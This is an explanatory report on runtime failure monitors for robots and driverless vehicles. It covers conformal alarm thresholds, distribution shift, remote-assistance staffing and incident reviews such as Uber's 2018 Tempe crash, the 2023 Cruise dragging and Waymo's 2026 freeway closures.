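Each row shows the best real-time or sampling method of its kind. Not every method works with every model, so each average covers two to four benchmarks. The model's own confidence is the weakest signal, as the rain cape example would suggest. The researchers timed two models, and sampling ten actions made them 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

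In tests on a real robot arm, the failure detector SAFE rated failed runs as riskier than successful ones in 86.8% of comparisons on tasks from its training data, but in only 64.2% on new tasks. Most tests of such detectors, including those of VLA-FAIL, use robot arms, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the detectors would work on a robot that drives around people.

### Setting the alarm with a conformal threshold

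A monitor triggers an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold that the engineer has to choose. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from recorded scores without requiring them to follow a particular distribution.

Suppose the engineer records 99 scores during normal operation and sorts them. They leave 100 places where a new score could fall: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. If the new score comes from the same conditions, each place is equally likely. An alarm that goes off above the 95th smallest score covers the top five places, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% on average. For n recorded scores and a permitted rate α, the threshold is the score at position

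k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only on average, because another 99 scores would give a slightly different threshold. For any one set of 99, the true false-alarm rate usually lies between about 2% and 10%. The method also limits only false alarms, so even a useless monitor, whose scores had nothing to do with danger, would meet the 5% limit.

A 5% limit requires at least 19 scores, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest of them. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs for each task. With so few runs, one unusual run can set the threshold so high that the monitor misses failures. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successful runs to set their thresholds for a block-handling task. Their distance measure alone caught only 7% of failures with one model and 3% with another,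 which they attribute to such outliers. The combined monitor caught 52% and 82%, respectively.

The combined monitor raised no false alarms with the first of those models. But going by the paper's figures, only about 18 successful runs were left for testing, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

### Pooling alarms over time

A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would be intolerable for the cart, because at 36,000 frames an hour it would produce 1,800 false alarms. The 99 scores would also be a poor sample if they came from consecutive frames, which cover only ten seconds in one aisle.

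Engineers therefore usually calibrate on whole runs. They take the highest score in each run and apply the conformal method to these maxima, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does with a 10% limit. Suppose the cart makes 20 three-minute trips an hour. With 99 recorded trips and the earlier 5% limit, it would raise a false alarm on at most one trip in 20, or about once an hour.

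This requires a higher threshold. A three-minute trip contains 1,800 frames, so the alarm must go off on no more than about one normal frame in 35,000, if the frames are independent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 4.0 standard deviations above the average. If the score climbs by one standard deviation every 0.2 s as the cart approaches something unfamiliar, it reaches the higher threshold about half a second after the lower one. At top speed, the cart travels about 70 cm in that time.

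Averaging scores over time also delays detection. In VLA-FAIL's measure of plan consistency, each new score counts for only 10% of the running average, so after a sudden jump the average takes seven new plans to move more than halfway to the new level. Seligmann and colleagues found that this strong smoothing was necessary for good detection, since a robot sometimes changes its plan for good reasons. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) makes the trade-off explicit by giving a monitor a single objective that combines few false alarms with early detection. *FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold change during a run to follow the normal rise and fall of the scores, which is harder when runs differ greatly in length.

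Even one false alarm an hour is a lot when dangerous failures are rare. In the earlier example, the cart completely missed a kneeling worker twice in 1,000 hours. A monitor that caught both cases would also raise about 1,000 false alarms in that time, and people would have to answer them.

### When conditions shift

The conformal guarantee holds only if the new scores come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, but a monitor for unfamiliar situations is most needed when the conditions differ.

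Monitors can raise more false alarms than the chosen limit allows. SAFE set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the limit on three of five benchmarks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* used a 10% limit, so about 90% of successful runs should have finished without an alarm. With one of the monitors tested on real robots, only 40% did, which suggests that conditions differed between calibration and testing.

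A shift can also make a monitor miss failures. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. At the 5% setting, SAFE scored 0.15 with the model π0, which means it caught roughly one failure in ten. An alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed.

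Rajaprakash and colleagues recorded extra runs with added objects and reworded instructions to prepare the detector. Using these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold raised F1 to 0.24. Using them only for training raised it to 0.41, probably because unusual but successful runs push the threshold up when they are used to set it. At more sensitive settings, the two versions scored about the same. The researchers caution that extra runs don't restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector may still fail on changes not included in those runs.

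An engineer can set a new threshold, but only after noticing that conditions have changed. For the cart, recording another 99 normal trips would take about five hours, during which the old threshold has no guarantee.

### What the robot does after an alarm

The least disruptive response is to slow down. If the cart drives at 0.5 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s for the next 5 m, a false alarm delays it by about 7 seconds, and at that speed the scanner can protect even a person who keeps walking. The cart can therefore slow down at a low threshold and respond more strongly only when scores are higher or alarms persist. In those cases, it might hand over to a simpler fallback controller, or stop and ask a person whether the object ahead is a pallet.

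The alarm has to leave enough time for the response. With a half-second delay, the cart must react to someone walking towards it when they are about 6.7 m away, rather than 5.1 m. Asking a person for help takes even longer, so the cart must wait in a safe state. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that human help offers little protection if the operator lacks the information or authority to act.

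Some detectors give more warning than others. On one simulated benchmark, SAFE predicted 40% of failures after the first step, before a human observer saw anything wrong. In the failed real-arm runs that the paper illustrates, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. An alarm at that point is early enough to call for help with a dropped cup, but one that came after a collision would be too late to protect a worker.

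Monitors can also miss a failure completely. Seligmann and colleagues note that VLA-FAIL may not react when a robot confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction, because both the plan and the internal numbers look normal. They advise against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for safety, especially around people.

### Updating risk estimates for each type of situation

A monitor checks the robot's current situation, but engineers also need to know in which kinds of situation the component is weak, so that they can restrict the robot there in advance. The *CUBICS* method (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) divides the operating domain into situations, such as "foggy at dawn or dusk", and keeps a separate estimate for each. The evidence for these estimates can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs on the robot but its output has no effect on safety.

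For each situation, the estimated detection rate is

(found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

The estimate starts at 50% before any cases are recorded, and each new case changes it less than the one before. The method also calculates uncertainty as 2 / (found + missed + 2), which falls from 1 towards 0 as cases accumulate. If the robot calculates an 80% probability of fog and a 20% probability of clear weather, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather.

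Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector for road scenes:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The combined figure does not show how the detector performed in fog, where the evidence of a weakness is stronger than Herd and colleagues suggest. They treat fog mainly as a situation that needs more data, and propose either restricting the vehicle in fog or testing it further. If the 22 people are independent cases, the true detection rate in fog is very probably below 46%, so the detector has a real weakness there. The cases may not be independent, though, since several people can appear in one image.

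For the cart, the situations might combine lighting, type of aisle and posture. Posture is the difficult one, because the cart can't record on its own that it missed a kneeling worker. The scanner could mark the moments when it found an object that the detector had not labelled as a person, and someone could check those images.

Ten properties with three values each would make 59,049 situations, and most would have little or no data. The method gives old evidence as much weight as new, so years of good results can hide a recent decline. It also has no estimate for situations that nobody defined, so the monitors must detect truly new situations.

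### Feeding monitor signals into a running risk model

A running risk model combines a monitor's signal with the rest of what the robot has measured. Suppose the cart's detector misses one person in 10,000 in familiar conditions and one in 20 in unfamiliar ones. If the monitor's score implies a 10% chance that conditions are unfamiliar, the chance of missing the next person is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0051

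This is about 50 times the normal figure. The cart could ignore it in an aisle closed to people and slow down in a busy one. Sinha and colleagues recommend this kind of judgement about the whole robot.

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) built such a model for a simulated line of closely spaced vehicles. A network reads speed-limit signs, and a monitor called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in the training data. SafeML tests the red, green and blue values separately and marks the image as unfamiliar if any of them shows a difference so large that it would occur by chance at most 1% of the time. Because each colour's test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, SafeML can flag up to 3% of familiar images even if the tests are accurate.

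The results go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item's probability depends on its direct causes. Other inputs include the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the quality of the distance sensors. The model outputs one of six states. The vehicle drives normally in the safest state, drives cautiously or slows down in the intermediate states, and may brake hard in a high-risk state. In a separate state for unreliable perception, it stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. Because the model treats a misread sign and a faulty distance sensor as different causes, the vehicle can respond differently to each.

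Arshadizadeh and colleagues studied how the approach could improve safety, but not whether it runs fast enough for a real vehicle. The approach's risk estimates depend on the probabilities engineers enter and on what the monitor can detect. For example, a monitor that compares colours would probably not flag a worker in a grey jacket beside grey plastic wrap, so the estimated risk would stay low as the cart approached.

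## Reducing supervision and learning from accidents

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm that the robot can't resolve, the robot usually has to request help from a person. To use fewer people per robot, an operator therefore needs to know how often the robots request help, how long each request takes to answer, and how often a robot needs help but doesn't request it. The last is the hardest to measure, and much of the evidence about it comes from accidents.

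### Withdrawing people in stages

Operators usually withdraw supervision in four stages, which differ mainly in who has to notice a problem.

| Stage | Who has to notice a problem | What a person can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A person beside the robot | the person | press the stop button |
| A remote person watching one robot | the person | stop the robot after a delay |
| Remote people answering calls from many robots | the robot | advise a robot that has slowed or stopped |
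| Nobody on routine work | the robot | recover or repair it afterwards |

At the second stage, distance already limits what a person can prevent. Suppose the cart's video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the person needs a second to react, and the stop command takes another quarter of a second. At top speed, the cart rolls 2.25 m in that time and then needs its usual 1.6 m to stop. From this stage on, the safety layer must prevent collisions without human help.

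The move to the third stage is the biggest change, because the robot now has to detect its own problems. An operator can test this beforehand by having a person watch the robot and count the problems it doesn't report. If the robot reports all of 300 observed problems, it probably misses fewer than 1%, by the rule of three. At one problem every two hours, observing 300 takes 600 hours.

Driverless cars went through similar stages. Waymo starts with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). When California first let Waymo test without anyone at the wheel, 60 other manufacturers were allowed to test only with safety drivers (Coren, 2018, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*). The state still required companies to monitor driverless test cars at all times.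 Even at the fourth stage, EU law may require someone who can stop the robot remotely.

### How many robots one person can serve

The staffing sum for the third stage is short:

robots per person = share of time the person is busy × time between calls / length of a call

A cart that needs 3 minutes of help every 2 hours takes up 2.5% of a person's time. If the operator wants that person busy half the time, one person can serve 0.5 × 120 / 3 = 20 carts. If each cart needs help only every 20 hours, one person can serve 200.

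These are averages, and calls don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and vary in length, half of the calls from the 20 carts arrive while the person is already helping another cart. The average wait is 3 minutes, and about one call in eleven waits more than 10 minutes. If ten people share 200 such carts, they are also busy half the time, but only about 4% of calls have to wait.

Sharing staff across a fleet helps much less when one cause stops many robots at once. If a new plastic wrap stops all 200 carts on the same morning, ten people need an hour to deal with them. If the company employs only one person because the carts are usually reliable, the same work takes ten hours. Greater reliability therefore leaves a fleet more exposed to shared failures, unless the operator keeps extra staff available. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a similar problem when it switched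 off traffic lights. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had sent a burst of requests for confirmation at the dark junctions, and that the resulting backlog had added to congestion.

California's new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. With one person serving 20 carts, about 46% of calls would wait longer than 30 seconds, so urgent calls need priority or separate staff.

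The sum also leaves out cases where a robot needs help but doesn't detect that it does. If the cart's detector missed a kneeling worker, the cart would not call anyone. A robot that calls for help less often looks cheaper to supervise, whether it has improved or become overconfident.

### What companies reveal about remote help

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how they use remote staff. All seven refused to say how often those staff help, according to the resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's remote staff can only advise a driverless truck, which acts on the advice if it finds a safe way to do so. Letters from four other companies, published with Aurora's, describe different arrangements.

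| Company | What remote staff may do | What the company discloses about the amount of help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | give information or advice | only that the frequency varies |
| May Mobility | suggest or approve driving choices | nothing, because it treats the rate as confidential |
| Motional | approve the car's plan or suggest another path | unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of calls in 2022 to about 6% |
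| Tesla | advise, change the path or, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph | no rate |
| Waymo | advise, or prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | about 70 staff on duty, for more than 3,000 cars |

Even if the companies published their rates, the numbers would be hard to compare. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars may request advice when they could proceed confidently without it, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Counting requests would therefore exaggerate how much the cars depend on people, while counting changed routes would miss the times when a person only approved the car's plan. For staffing, the most useful figure is minutes of human attention per hour of operation.

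Waymo's figures allow a rough upper limit on the share of driving time in which its cars get human help. Human Progress published an argument that 70 agents could cover 3,000 vehicles only if the cars handled most situations alone. It contrasted this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars. The 3,000 vehicles include parked cars, however. Waymo reports more than 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week. If the cars average 20 mph, about 1,200 are driving at any moment, or 17 per agent. The agents supply 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride and about 6% of the cars' driving time. The true share of driving time with human help must be lower, since agents also wait between calls and do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. The argument therefore still holds when only moving cars are counted. The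 chief executive of Waymo's former rival Cruise said in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time.

Motional's percentages are shares of all calls, and the company doesn't say how the total number changed. If all other kinds of call stayed as frequent as before, the fall from 90% to 6% would mean that the total dropped by almost 90%. The remaining calls may take longer on average if driving round a static obstacle was one of the easier problems.

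Companies that make humanoids tend to publish how much work the robots did rather than how much help they received, as AGIBOT did after its shop trial. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes an eight-hour shift in which two Xiaomi humanoids sorted factory parts without reported malfunctions. Xiaomi declined to say how many parts they sorted.

Remote staff can also introduce errors. According to the senator's office, every company assured it that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The senator's office asks whether a slow connection contributed. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies.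 Waymo's averages were 150 milliseconds for US staff and 250 for staff in the Philippines. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. That limit matters less for advice to a stopped car, but it applies to Tesla's remote driving, for which the company gave no delay figures.

### Why people miss rare failures

The earlier stages depend on people noticing failures, and people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

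People supervising a robot miss a larger share of its failures when failures are rare, which reduces the benefit of improving the robot. Suppose its dangerous failures fall from ten per 1,000 hours to one, and the supervisor's miss rate rises from 7% to 30% as a result. Uncaught failures then fall from 0.7 to 0.3 per 1,000 hours, so a tenfold reduction in the robot's failures makes the pair only about twice as safe. The supervisor also gets less practice at taking over, and the remaining failures may be the most difficult ones.

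Boredom can cause supervision to fail completely. Coren reports that in June 2018 a Waymo test driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the self-driving software, and the minivan crashed. Answering calls suits people better than watching because each call requires them to do something, but long shifts are still tiring. Among the companies that answered the senator, Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

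### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The NTSB published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 100 m away. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. After each switch it didn't use her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's lane. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

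The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid stopping for false alarms, and the car, moving at about 19 m/s, covered another 19 m during the delay. The cart's rule of waiting for three detections in a row involves the same compromise between false alarms and late braking. Uber's car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system that could have served as a safety layer, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving.

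The driver was looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown phone use. It had therefore reduced supervision without evidence that the remaining person was paying attention. When Uber resumed road tests, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention, left Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay.

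### The Cruise pedestrian dragging, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Both reports appeared in January 2024.

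Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal collision, but it was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact. The woman's legs remained visible to one of the cameras, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. Pulling over is normally a sensible way for a car in traffic to reach a safe state, but here it caused further injury because the choice of safe state depended on a perception system that had just failed.

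Remote staff could not have prevented this because the second movement lasted only seconds. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's staff made matters worse by playing video of the crash to regulators without pointing out the dragging. Connection problems may have kept some viewers from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company later updated 950 cars to stay put after such a collision. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

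### Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo's case is less severe, since the company reported no collisions or injuries, but it shows more about how to withdraw and restore supervision. The account of events up to July comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator. The autumn count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

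| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and resumes freeway driving on 25 June |
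| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, which covers 4,488 cars and has no finished remedy |

According to Waymo's filing, the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would correct only the first problem, because a car that detects the cones can still drive between them.

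Remote assistance offered little protection, because Waymo's agents wait for a car to request help. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 in May, said his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026), so the car had probably not recognised its mistake. The June update let remote staff do more once a car had entered a construction zone, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Cars still depend on that detection both to slow down earlier and to request help.

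The counts are too crude to show whether the update helped. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November, but the rates can't be compared without freeway mileage. Entries also came in groups, with seven on a single day in May and three on 5 November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the operator should close that stretch to the whole fleet as soon as one car makes a mistake there. The warehouse should likewise close an aisle to every cart after one unexplained failure there.

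California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the closed lanes contained workers and equipment, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. The DMV also cited a car that tried to get round highway patrol vehicles on 6 November. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that they followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. When a problem recurs after a fix, regulators have good reason to intervene before anyone gets hurt. The statistics showing Waymo's low crash rate on city streets don't address the DMV's concern because they leave out freeways.

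### A delivery robot on a kerb ramp and a humanoid in a shop

Even a slow robot can endanger someone by stopping in the wrong place. In October 2019 a Starship delivery robot in Pittsburgh stopped on the ramp between the pavement and a crossing. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, wrote in *CityLab* that it blocked her way off the road as the traffic lights were changing. The University of Pittsburgh paused the trial. The designers probably thought it was safe for the robot to wait at the kerb, just as stopping in front of a fire exit might seem safe for the cart. An operator who checked only for collisions or emergency stops would have missed the problem.

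AGIBOT's cleaning robot had a different problem. It had no suitable response to a full bin, an ordinary obstacle to its work, and wandered out of the Shanghai shop instead of waiting for help. Neely advises buyers to ask a supplier for the robot's exception log, and specifically how often the robot stops, what it does next and who notices. The last question matters most on a night shift without a manager, because a robot may not report that it has left its post.

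### Monitoring robots in service

The operator's first duty after withdrawing supervision is to keep records that can reveal such cases. May Mobility adds every remote suggestion to the vehicle's log, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. These audits improve the help staff give, but they cover only robots that had contact with a person. To find cases without that contact, someone has to review a random sample of trips without a call, along with every safety stop and complaint. The log should also record the software version, the request, the answer, the response time, and whether the robot followed the answer.

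Operators also have to watch for conditions that the robot can't handle, and narrow the operating domain when they find one. According to an NHTSA recall notice, after Waymo learned that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. The cart's operator could close an aisle whenever the floor is wet.

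Software updates need the same caution, because installing a fix doesn't prove that it works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of software that let cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still on or its stop sign was still out. All the affected cars already had the new software. But Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating further incidents, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

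An operator can try an update on a few robots under closer supervision. If a fault used to occur once every 100 hours, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen after 300 hours without it. Five carts running 16 hours a day would reach that total in four days. Rarer faults take longer to test for. Waymo's spring incidents fell on three dates in 38 days, so Waymo would have needed about 38 days without an incident, at the same level of freeway driving, to show any improvement from road experience alone. It resumed freeway service nine days after it began the update, so it must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as simulation or supervised tests.

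Finally, the operator should decide in advance when to restore supervision. If the cart fleet averages one unexplained emergency stop a month, four or more in a month would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable trigger for putting observers back in the aisles. A single failure to detect a person should also be enough. The operator can restore supervision only in the part of the operating domain where the evidence has worsened. In mid-November, Waymo's cars were still driving on city streets without a human driver, while its freeway tests continued with specialists behind the wheel, Potter reports. Before driverless cars can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.
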